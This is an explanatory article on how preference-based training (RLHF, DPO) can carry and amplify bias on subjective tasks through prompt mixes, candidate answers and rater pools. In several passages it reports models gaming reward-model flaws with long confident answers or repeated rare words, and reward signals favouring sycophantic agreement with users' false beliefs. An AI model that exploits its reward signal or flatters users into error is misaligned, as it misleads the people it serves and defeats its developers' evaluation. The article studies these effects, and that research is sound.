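# Bias in preference-based alignment for subjective tasks: prompts, raters and metrics

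## From human ratings to a reward signal

Preference-based alignment methods train AI models on comparative judgements. A person or another model compares two answers to the same request and records which is better, and training then makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), drew wide attention with ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training large language models. Developers use these methods where they cannot write a rule for a good answer. A program can check a sum or test code, but no comparable check exists for a poem, a joke, advice or a picture, so the judgements have to serve as the standard. If they contain an unintended bias, the trained model will tend to have the same bias, often more strongly.

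### One request through the pipeline

The request "write a short poem about loss" starts as one prompt in a large collection. The prompt mix, meaning the share of each kind of prompt, determines how much of the later training concerns poems rather than spreadsheets or recipes.

A language model then writes two or more poems in reply, which form the candidate set. The model is usually the one the developer is about to train, or a closely related one. Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that ratings of a model's own typical output are more effective training data than ratings of text from unrelated models.

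Next, a rater, a person who judges model outputs, reads two of the poems and picks one. This produces a preference pair, meaning two answers to one prompt and a record of which one the rater chose. Some rating forms also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of up to eight points, but training commonly uses only the choice itself. Lambert points out in the chapter *Preference Data* that "chosen" means only better than the alternative, and both candidates may be poor. In many public datasets, a language model, called a model rater, now judges the outputs instead of a person.

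The developer uses the preference pairs to fit a reward model, which can give any answer a score, including answers that no rater has seen. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If poems A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give each poem a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring poem 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Read backwards, the formula turns a winning percentage into a score gap: the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. Only gaps matter. Adding the same number to every score changes no prediction, so a score by itself does not indicate that a poem is good, only how it should fare against another poem.

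In practice the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each preference pair, fitting tries to reduce the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

which is large when the rejected poem has the higher score and close to zero when the chosen poem leads by a wide margin. If 70 raters in 100 prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest when the gap equals ln(70/30), or about 0.85. A real dataset spreads its ratings over a great many different pairs, so the reward model has to generalise from what those pairs have in common. Rhyme, length and tone recur across thousands of pairs. The particular thing that made one elegy moving may occur once.

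In the last step the developer trains the policy, the model that is to produce high-scoring answers. It writes poems, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring poems become more probable. Without a brake, this process finds flaws in the reward model; Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and rare words repeated because they happen to raise the score. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximise

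average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the initial model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Most RLHF implementations still use this penalty in 2026.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the policy that solves the problem above exactly. In that solution, an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its old probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry compares two answers to the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels, and the loss for a preference pair becomes

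−log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]),

where π is the policy in training and π₀ the starting policy. The developer can minimise this directly on the preference pairs. DPO removes a component but keeps the assumptions: it relies on the same Bradley–Terry formula and aims at the same optimum. A leaning in the pairs has the same route into the policy.

### How training enlarges a small leaning

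Suppose raters compare pairs of poems about loss that differ only in whether they rhyme, and choose the rhymed version 52% of the time. Few people would notice such a slight preference in conversation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this preference corresponds to a score gap of ln(52/48), or about 0.08.

What training does with that gap follows from the optimum of the KL-regularised objective:

π*(answer) = π₀(answer) × exp(reward/β) / Z,

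where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its history through the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and through control theory, and notes that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it. For any two answers the constant Z cancels, and the new odds are the old odds multiplied by exp(gap/β). *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, derives the same ratio, so the arithmetic holds for pictures as much as for poems.

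According to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Over that range, a gap of 0.08 has these effects:

| β | Odds of rhyme multiply by | Share of rhymed poems, from 50% at the start | Share of rhymed poems, from 10% at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 69% | 20% |
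| 0.05 | 5.0 | 83% | 36% |
| 0.01 | about 3,000 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

Slocum and colleagues show that the optimal policy in effect raises the raters' vote shares to the power 1/β. When raters are nearly tied, the model clearly favors the majority's choice at β = 0.1 and almost always gives it at β = 0.01. Larger majorities produce the same near-uniformity at higher values of β. With an 80:20 split, the model gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time at β = 0.1.

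These figures rest on strong assumptions. The reward model must fit the raters' choices exactly, training must reach the optimum, and rhyme must be independent of everything else that affects the score. The last assumption rarely holds, and this can greatly affect the result. In one hypothetical case, all unrhymed poems have the same score, and nine in ten rhymed poems beat them 55% of the time. In the tenth, the rhyme has forced an absurd line, and the poem wins only 10% of the time. Rhymed poems still win 50.5% of all comparisons, but their average score is about 0.04 lower than that of unrhymed poems, because scores are logarithmic and the absurd poems' very low scores outweigh the others' small advantage. Training with a large β, which changes the model only slightly, would therefore make rhyme slightly rarer. At β = 0.1, training makes rhyme more common because it nearly eliminates the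 absurd poems and multiplies the competent rhymed ones. If rhymed and unrhymed poems were equally likely before training, rhymed poems would be about 6.7 times as likely as unrhymed ones afterward.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general result behind this example. A feature becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with exp(reward/β) among the starting policy's answers, where β is the reciprocal of the paper's β. When training is weak, the condition is simply that answers with the feature have a higher average reward than answers without it. A bare majority of wins is therefore not enough to predict whether the feature becomes more common.

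They also tested the predicted direction of change on real reward models, using sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each factual question with such a belief attached, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers the higher average score. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score and fell on the others. This is good evidence that a reward gap predicts which way behaviour will move, but it does not confirm the size of the movement in the table, because picking the best of several answers is a different procedure from KL-regularised training.

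Real models probably depart from the ideal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can produce either too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the dataset. The 52:48 example is best read as showing the pressure that a small gap exerts, not as predicting what a particular model will do.

### What counts as bias

Whether that 52:48 leaning is a bias depends on what the reward signal was meant to represent. Bias here means a gap between the reward signal and its stated target that more data of the same kind would not close. The target has to specify which people, which prompts and which quality the signal is meant to represent.

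*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out the standard mathematical treatment, in which each rating is a sample from the preferences of a population. The mathematics works for any population, so the developer has to specify a target population. If the target is adult readers of English, and they prefer rhyme 52 times in 100, then a reward gap of 0.08 is accurate and there is no bias. If they prefer rhyme only 45 times in 100, the correct gap is about −0.20, and a gap of 0.08 has the wrong sign.

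Prompts and qualities raise the same issue. Readers may want rhyme in a birthday verse but dislike it in an elegy, and a single figure for "poems" would then depend on how many prompts ask for each. They may also find a rhymed poem more pleasant but an unrhymed one more moving. A rater who must pick "the better poem" then has to decide which quality matters more, and the preference pair doesn't record that decision. Until a developer specifies all three, no one can prove or refute a claim that the reward signal is biased.

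Unlike a leaning, random error shrinks as ratings accumulate. With 100 independent comparisons, the sampling error on a 50% share is about 5 percentage points, too large to detect a true leaning of 2 points. With 10,000 comparisons, the error falls to half a point and the leaning can be detected, but the additional data does not reduce it.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same distinction for raters who work under stress. If a fifth of all ratings come from strained raters, and strain raises their chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53:47 in the pooled data, a score gap of 0.12, however many ratings the developer buys. If strain instead pushed individual raters in random directions around the same average, the effect would shrink as more raters were added. It would shrink more slowly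 if raters shared working conditions. In the paper's illustrative figures, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, give only about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has yet measured the size of such effects in real preference data, so the example shows only that they are possible.

Careless clicking falls between the two categories. If 80% of attentive raters prefer A and a fifth of all ratings are coin flips, the recorded share preferring A settles at 74%, however many more such ratings are collected. A is still correctly ranked first, but by too small a margin. By the definition above, this is a bias in the size of the score gap but not in its direction.

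People who read the same two poems carefully can prefer different ones. Such honest disagreement is neither error nor bias, and a split vote may describe the target population exactly. But a single score gap discards most of the information in the split. A gap of 0.08 could come from raters who are all nearly indifferent, or from 52 who love rhyme and 48 who hate it. The ratings also don't show how much of a split is real disagreement. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and add that much of it is probably noise.

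They also object to how training handles real disagreement. A reward model can represent an 80:20 split accurately while the optimal policy almost never produces the minority's choice. Under the definition used here, that is amplification by the training objective, not bias in the reward signal, though the distinction may matter little to people in the 20%. Their remedy splits the KL penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the policy near its starting point. At one setting, the policy's output matches the population's shares, weighted by the starting policy. In their experiments, a setting between that one and ordinary training worked best, which they attribute partly to noise in the ratings.

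### Why subjective tasks are harder

Shapira and colleagues could identify the faulty reward gaps because their questions had known answers. When a reward model scores a false statement above its correction, an outsider can point to the error without asking anyone's opinion. In an example from Lambert's textbook, by contrast, two frontier models each wrote a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. There is no factual answer to which poem is better, so a reward model's preference for the first can't be checked in the same way.

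The usual safeguards are weaker in this setting. Developers can test whether a reward model predicts held-back preference pairs, but those pairs come from the same prompts and raters as the training pairs and share their biases, so a heavily biased model can still score well. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports, from earlier work, that raters tend to favour text to which a language model already assigns high probability, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward that captures their preferences perfectly can therefore still favour the conventional answer. Detecting such a bias requires a comparison from outside the original data, such as different raters, different prompts, or two versions of a poem that differ in a single feature.

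Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from. Some think it begins with the prompts and candidate answers, since raters can't vote for free verse if every candidate poem rhymes. Others point to the raters, whose tastes may differ from those of the target population. A third view is that the rating task introduces bias, because a rater with no real preference between two poems must still choose one, and the choice may reflect length, order or mood. A fourth is that the bias comes from scoring, which turns many conflicting judgements into one number per answer. All four problems can occur in a single dataset, and each could produce the same 52:48 split.

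## The view that bias begins with the prompts and the answers on offer

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. A reward signal can therefore misrepresent people's preferences even if every rater is honest and careful and the raters match the target population.

The standard mathematical description of preference data makes the point precisely. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the probability of recording a particular choice as a product:

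P(prompt, answers A and B, A chosen) = μ(prompt) × π(A | prompt) × π(B | prompt) × p(A beats B | prompt).

Here μ is the prompt mix, π is the model that writes the candidates, and p is the probability that people prefer A. Only p describes anyone's preferences. If μ is close to zero for elegies, or π is close to zero for unrhymed ones, the dataset will contain almost no comparisons involving unrhymed elegies, whatever readers think of them.

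*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a dataset can have very diverse participants and still let them express only a narrow range of opinions. For this reason, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, first identify which preferences a preference dataset can measure, and then which ones its raters actually expressed.

### How the prompt mix changes the winner

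Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons on creative prompts and 45% on political ones. Its overall result depends on the share of each:

- With 70% creative and 30% political prompts, it wins 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 45 = 55.5%.
- With 20% creative and 80% political prompts, it wins 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 45 = 48%.

The model and the raters are the same in both cases. The model comes out ahead whenever creative prompts make up more than a third of the total. Another 10,000 ratings on the first mix would make the 55.5% estimate more precise but would not show that the figure is 48% on the second mix.

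The problem is most direct when a single number determines a decision, such as a model's place on a leaderboard or the choice between two versions of a model. A reward model is less exposed to it because it takes the prompt as input along with the answer, so it can in principle learn that a playful style suits stories and harms political explanations. But it needs enough political pairs to learn this, and where those are scarce it will tend to apply what it learned from the stories. This kind of carry-over happened when a reward meant for one ChatGPT personality spread to others, as discussed below under scoring.

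Developers choose the mix of prompts partly by taste and partly by experiment. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports an early decision to limit prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, to 35% of the mix. A footnote gives the reason: "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too." The developers also started from a nearly uniform random sample of 100,000 prompts and tested how preference pairs from each domain affected the result. Adding more code prompts made the model score worse on code, so developers can't predict the effect of a prompt mix from the percentages alone.

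### What people discuss when they can choose

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let people choose their own subjects and recorded their choices. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the UK and the US. Of these, 1,396 held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them or tied to their values, and two about something on which people around them would disagree. Up to four models answered the opening message in 50 words or fewer, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model.

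The models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, are long out of date. The method still matters, and so does how much the results shifted when the prompts or the people changed.

The instructions strongly affected what participants wrote about. Kirk and colleagues grouped 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics by similarity. How often each topic came up varied significantly with the instructions, except for climate change. People who had to raise a controversy wrote about abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict, while those with a free choice asked more about recipes, travel and popular culture. A developer who collects only unguided conversations will therefore get many about recipes and few about abortion, even from the same participants.

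Topics also varied somewhat with who the participants were. With the condition held constant, 11% of the links between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people discussed gender more than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and participants from every other region raised abortion less often than Americans. But different groups often asked similar things. In 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts, the mix of participants was at least as diverse as random sampling would produce. One cluster, around the question "Does God exist?", contained seven religious and seven irreligious people. Participants who asked nearly the same question still preferred different answers, so the choice of prompts cannot explain all the disagreement.

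The models' ranks depended on the type of conversation. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well on controversial topics and much less well in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Across the three conditions, Zephyr fell up to five places below its overall rank and Claude 2 rose up to six places above. Refusals may partly explain this, since participants marked them down heavily, but refusals, length and formatting together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

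Ranks also changed with region. Llama-7b fell seven places among participants from Asia, Mistral-7b gained seven in Africa, and PaLM 2 dropped four in the US. These shifts are less certain, because Kirk and colleagues found a lot of noise among the top ten models even with samples of 100 people. Prolific's much newer *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models up to June 2026, gives another reason for caution about regional or other group tastes. It reports that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge.

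Kirk and colleagues also simulated a developer who lets a panel choose one model for everyone. They drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative samples, plus panels of 100 made up entirely of men, white people or people aged 45 and over, and checked how the wider population had rated each panel's favourite. Small panels were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. Panels from a single group tended to leave everyone else worse off. In the US, all-male panels produced worse results for the population than mixed panels of the same size. All-white panels seemed to do slightly better than mixed ones on the population average, but non-white people did worse under them. The most popular model was the first choice of only 45% of the Americans who saw it beside three others.

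PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so replacing one panel with another changes both the mix of prompts and the raters. The simulation shows that the choice of panel matters, but not whether the difference comes from the prompts' topics or the raters' preferences.

Before their conversations, the participants also described in their own words how an AI model should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded these 1,500 statements by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49%, and no other value reached 25%. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. They also often distinguished what a model should do by default from what it should do on request, which a choice between two answers cannot record. The percentages are rough, since the statements averaged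 40 words and two human coders agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49). The survey question also invited people to say how behaviour should differ between contexts, so they may not have raised the distinction spontaneously. Their responses still fit the broader argument, because they expressed the preference when asked.

### Preferences that the candidates leave out

A well-chosen prompt is of little use if all its answers are alike. For example, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, a reward model may learn about format or refusals but nothing about subtle differences in truthfulness.

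In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) investigated whether ordinary candidate sets omit answers that many people want. One of their examples is the message "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model rarely writes the religious reply, religious raters will rarely be able to choose it, however many of them there are.

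The researchers first measured which answers people prefer when the choices reflect different values. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries: the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose among four short answers to each. One was the default answer of the model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had selected the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one balanced between them.

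Most of the prompts used one of two scales that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Each choice counted as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a person's score on each scale was the average of their choices. Most people were near the middle, but every country had substantial numbers in all four corners of the resulting chart. Scores varied much more within countries than between them.

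The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. GPT-4o classified each answer by comparing it with the balanced answer that people had seen, and its labels agreed with hand-made ones 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and scale. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational, self-expression corner, and they matched only 41% of the human preference scores. The models leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

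Zhang and colleagues calculated the 41% by taking the lowest model score on each scale and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure measures how much of the human range the models cover on two scales, so it doesn't mean that 59% of people dislike the models' answers. It also excludes choices of the default Llama answer, which people picked 61% of the time in the US and 35% in India. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually resembled one of the other options, which gave that side of the scale two of the four answers. Including them shifts people's scores towards self-expression, which would probably raise the 41%, but preferences still range widely from traditional to secular-rational.

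Training can favor an alternative only if the candidate set contains one. On average across the models, four independently sampled answers included a traditional one for only 15% of prompts and a survival-oriented one for 30%. If the chance of a traditional answer were equal for every prompt, 15% would mean that about one answer in 25 was traditional, since 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably increase the variety of values.

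Zhang and colleagues found a simple remedy, which was to ask one model for four answers in a single request and tell it that these should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of answer in the set makes a second of the same kind less likely. With this method, traditional answers appeared for 60% of prompts and survival-oriented ones for 53%.

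To test whether this affects what a model learns, they took the PRISM prompts and prepared three versions of the candidate answers. A model rater picked whichever answer best expressed a target value, so the selection criterion was the same in all three. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which they fine-tuned on the chosen answers and then trained with DPO. Each figure is the trained model's win rate against the original model on the target value, as judged by the same rater. A win rate of 50% means no change.

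| Target value | Candidates sampled from one model | Candidates sampled from 21 models | Deliberately different candidates from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The Bradley–Terry loss explains the pattern. If a share p of ratings favours answer A over answer B, the average push that training gives to the score gap is

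p − σ(gap).

If two answers are equally secular, a rater with traditional tastes has no reason to prefer either, so p is 0.5 and the push starts at zero. If one answer is clearly more traditional and the rater picks it nine times in ten, p is 0.9 and the push starts at 0.4. In a related result, *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that training on the prompts whose answers differed most in preference consistently beat training on prompts chosen at random.

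This is strong evidence that candidates matter, because only the candidates changed, not the prompts or the rater. But the results are less uniform than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they write that standard methods fail on ordinary candidates. DPO moved the small model some way towards self-expression even with ordinary samples. When the researchers showed the model ten examples instead of training it, the deliberately different candidates did worse on survival values than PRISM's original answers (43% against 49%). The reinforcement learning results are also harder to compare, because several runs with the new candidates used a weaker KL penalty, whereas the DPO runs in the table all used the same one.

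Another limit is that the researchers asked for diverse values and then tested for values, so the same request might not bring out useful variety in rhyme, humour or tone. They acknowledge that the evidence for their remedy is weaker than the evidence for the problem, because it covers only these two scales.

They then used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters. These raters were not the people in the YouGov survey, but they came from the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Each conversation opens with three deliberately different answers and one default answer.

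### Agreeable answers in three datasets

If prompts and candidate answers shape what a dataset records, datasets built in different ways should show different preferences. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment on one tendency, agreement with the user. Chatbot Arena holds votes from visitors to a public website, who usually compare answers from two different models. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves.

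The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept those in which the user made a claim. A language model graded every answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
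|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, in percentage points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Examples with factual claims | 91.7% | 86.4% | 59.4% |
| Examples with moral or interpersonal claims | 12.6% | 18.1% | 30.2% |
| Examples with claims about the user's own character or state | 13.3% | 9.8% | 37.0% |

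An example can contain several kinds of claim, so the last three rows don't add up to 100%.

The prompts differ, which affects what the gap means. HH-RLHF is mostly about factual matters and has a larger share of valid claims than Chatbot Arena, which has more invalid claims and more users who seem unwilling to hear disagreement. When a user is right about a fact, the agreeable answer is usually also the correct one, and raters in all three datasets leaned towards it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement because the user is right, yet still teach a model that agreement in general earns reward. This bias would come from the prompt mix and do harm on the kinds of prompts that were rare in training.

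The mix of claims does not fully explain the difference between the datasets, because the gap also varies among claims of the same kind. For valid factual claims, it was +14.5 points in HH-RLHF, +14.2 in Chatbot Arena and +4.1 in Community Alignment. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was +3.4, +23.4 and −2.3, in the same order. Language does not explain the difference either, since the gap in the English part of Community Alignment was only +0.7. The remaining explanations include the candidate answers, the raters and the instructions, whose effects the study cannot separate.

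In Community Alignment, the two answers tied on agreeableness in seven pairs out of ten, so raters seldom had a choice on this point. The answers differed in values by design, but apparently not in how far they went along with the user. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, so the two-point difference between their gaps comes almost entirely from the number of ties. In Community Alignment the figure was 52%, which suggests that its small gap is due only partly to the scarcity of choices.

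Grading by two other models also showed a positive gap in every dataset. The three graders had only fair to moderate agreement on which answer in a pair was more agreeable (kappas of 0.29 to 0.41), so the overall direction is more trustworthy than the result for any single subgroup. The researchers did not train models on these preferences. Reweighting the data by topic, one of the audit steps described later, would be a natural next test.

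### Are real users' prompts the right target?

Some developers would answer that the prompts their users send are already the right ones. If 70% of requests are creative, a 70:30 mix is accurate, and adding political prompts would only distort it. PRISM is artificial by this standard because about 61% of its conversations followed an instruction to discuss values or controversy.

The objection is sound if the stated target is the current traffic of one product. It is weaker when developers borrow prompts from a public source. Kirk and colleagues describe Chatbot Arena and WildChat as coming from narrow communities and containing a large share of coding and other practical tasks. When they applied their ranking method to Chatbot Arena's votes, the GPT models ranked significantly higher than in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr ranked significantly lower. They could not tell whether the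 topics, the people or the incentives caused the difference, but a developer who took either ranking to represent the public's preferences would have wrongly predicted the other.

Sampling prompts from chatbot traffic gives weight to each request rather than each person. If a tenth of users send half the prompts, their interests receive half the weight. People who never use chatbots receive none, and neither do those who quit because the answers did not suit them. Someone who has learned that a model handles religious questions badly may stop asking them, which would make interest in religion look lower than it is.

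Even projects that set out to include such people have trouble reaching them. PRISM's participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers, and 84% had already used a language model in some form. Zhang and colleagues found that raters over 55 struggled with the software so much that they needed live help by video call. All the raters in that study had to know some English, even if they rated in another language, and 69% of those in India were men. The researchers' prepared prompts for Community Alignment excluded politics, physical health and mental health, although raters could raise these subjects in their own prompts.

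Natural conversations may also reveal some preferences poorly. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on Prolific's HUMAINE project, in which people talk to two anonymous models about whatever matters to them and then compare them. Participants declared a tie in only 10% of verdicts on the overall winner, but in 65% of verdicts on trust, ethics and safety, probably because most everyday conversations give the models no occasion to differ on ethics. A developer who wants to know which model people trust in a moral dilemma would have to include moral dilemmas among the prompts, even if users rarely bring them up.

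Nor do real prompts fix the candidates. A grieving person's message can be entirely genuine and still receive four secular replies.

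## The view that bias comes from who does the rating

Even with well-chosen prompts and varied candidate answers, a reward signal can be biased because the raters' tastes differ from those of the target population. When preferences vary between groups, a pool drawn from one group misrepresents the rest, and a developer can correct the signal by recruiting other raters. Recruiting does not help when nearly everyone has the same preference, for example for familiar phrasing, because new raters will share it. A shared preference counts as a bias only if the stated target is something other than what people choose, such as how original or well made a poem is.

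### The first rater pools

Early systems learned from very few people. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, on the judgements of about 40 contractors, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). OpenAI had selected contractors partly by how well their rankings and their flagging of sensitive text matched the researchers' own, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement, so the pool reflected the researchers' judgement as well as the contractors' backgrounds. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a paper on an earlier OpenAI project, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) surveyed 21 raters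 and described them as more likely to be White and American.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used workers in the US from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Roughly 20 of these workers supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers let the workers' common sense define "helpful" and "harmless", and wrote that they had avoided the question of how a deployed model should behave.

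These surveys describe the raters but don't compare groups, so they can't show whether a different pool would have chosen differently.

### Trained writers and general raters judge the same prose

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, made such a comparison for literary prose. They picked 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes then followed the same instructions to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of these authors.

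Raters saw one human and one AI excerpt in random order, without labels, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The expert raters were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The general raters were 516 college-educated people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. The two groups made 10,920 judgements in total. Unlike PRISM's simulated panels, both groups did the same task with the same pool of excerpts.

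In a second round, the researchers trained ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors before it wrote. The table shows both rounds' results. An odds ratio below 1 favours the human text, and one above 1 favours the AI text. Kappa measures agreement between raters beyond chance, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| | Experts: odds ratio (AI win rate) | General raters: odds ratio (AI win rate) | Kappa, experts | Kappa, general raters |
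|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting, writing quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary prompting, match to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| After training on the author's books, writing quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| After training on the author's books, match to the author's style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) | 0.54 | 0.26 |

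The odds ratios are easy to misread because each is the square of the AI text's odds of winning. Each ratio compares the odds that a rater picks an AI excerpt with the odds that a rater picks a human one, and in a choice between two texts, one of these odds is the inverse of the other. The win probabilities that Chakrabarty and colleagues give for the second round fit this reading, and the same conversion produces the percentages for the first. An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that experts chose the AI text about 27% of the time, which is a strong preference for human writing but weaker than the "six- to eight-fold" preference they describe.

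Under ordinary prompting, the two groups disagreed about which text was better. If a developer pooled their quality ratings and experts supplied a tenth of them, the AI text would win about 54% of comparisons. The human text would come out ahead only if experts supplied more than about 24% of the ratings. The right mix depends on whether the developer wants prose that appeals to college-educated readers or to trained writers.

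The general raters hardly agreed with one another, but as a group they chose the AI text more often than not. The 95% confidence interval for their odds ratio on quality is 1.53 to 2.15, which excludes the no-preference value of 1. Their low kappa could reflect varied tastes or weak preferences, and this experiment doesn't show which.

Experts and general raters seem to disagree partly because they react differently to recognisably artificial prose. The researchers ran each excerpt through Pangram, a program that detects AI text. The odds of experts choosing an excerpt for its style were about one-sixth as high at the highest detection score as at the lowest. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. General raters' judgements of style barely changed with the detection score, and on quality they slightly favoured excerpts with higher scores.

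Training on the authors' books removed most of these signs. Pangram flagged 97% of the AI excerpts in the first round and 3% in the second, and both groups now preferred the AI text. On quality, the gap between experts and general raters fell from about 31 percentage points to 12, which was still statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The second round used one model and 30 authors instead of three models and 50, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable. But the raters came from the same two groups throughout, which suggests that the size of the gap depends heavily on the texts being compared. A developer who measured the gap on clumsy AI prose would overestimate it for better prose.

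*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same kind of contest with 28 expert and 131 general raters. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases at first, but preferred the AI text in 62% after the AI was trained on the books. General raters preferred the AI text throughout. The 82.7% is higher than the 73% implied by the table, perhaps because the researchers counted majority verdicts. If three experts each choose the human text 73% of the time, independently of one another, the majority will favour it about 83% of the time. The experts appear to be the same people in both papers, so this is not an independent replication.

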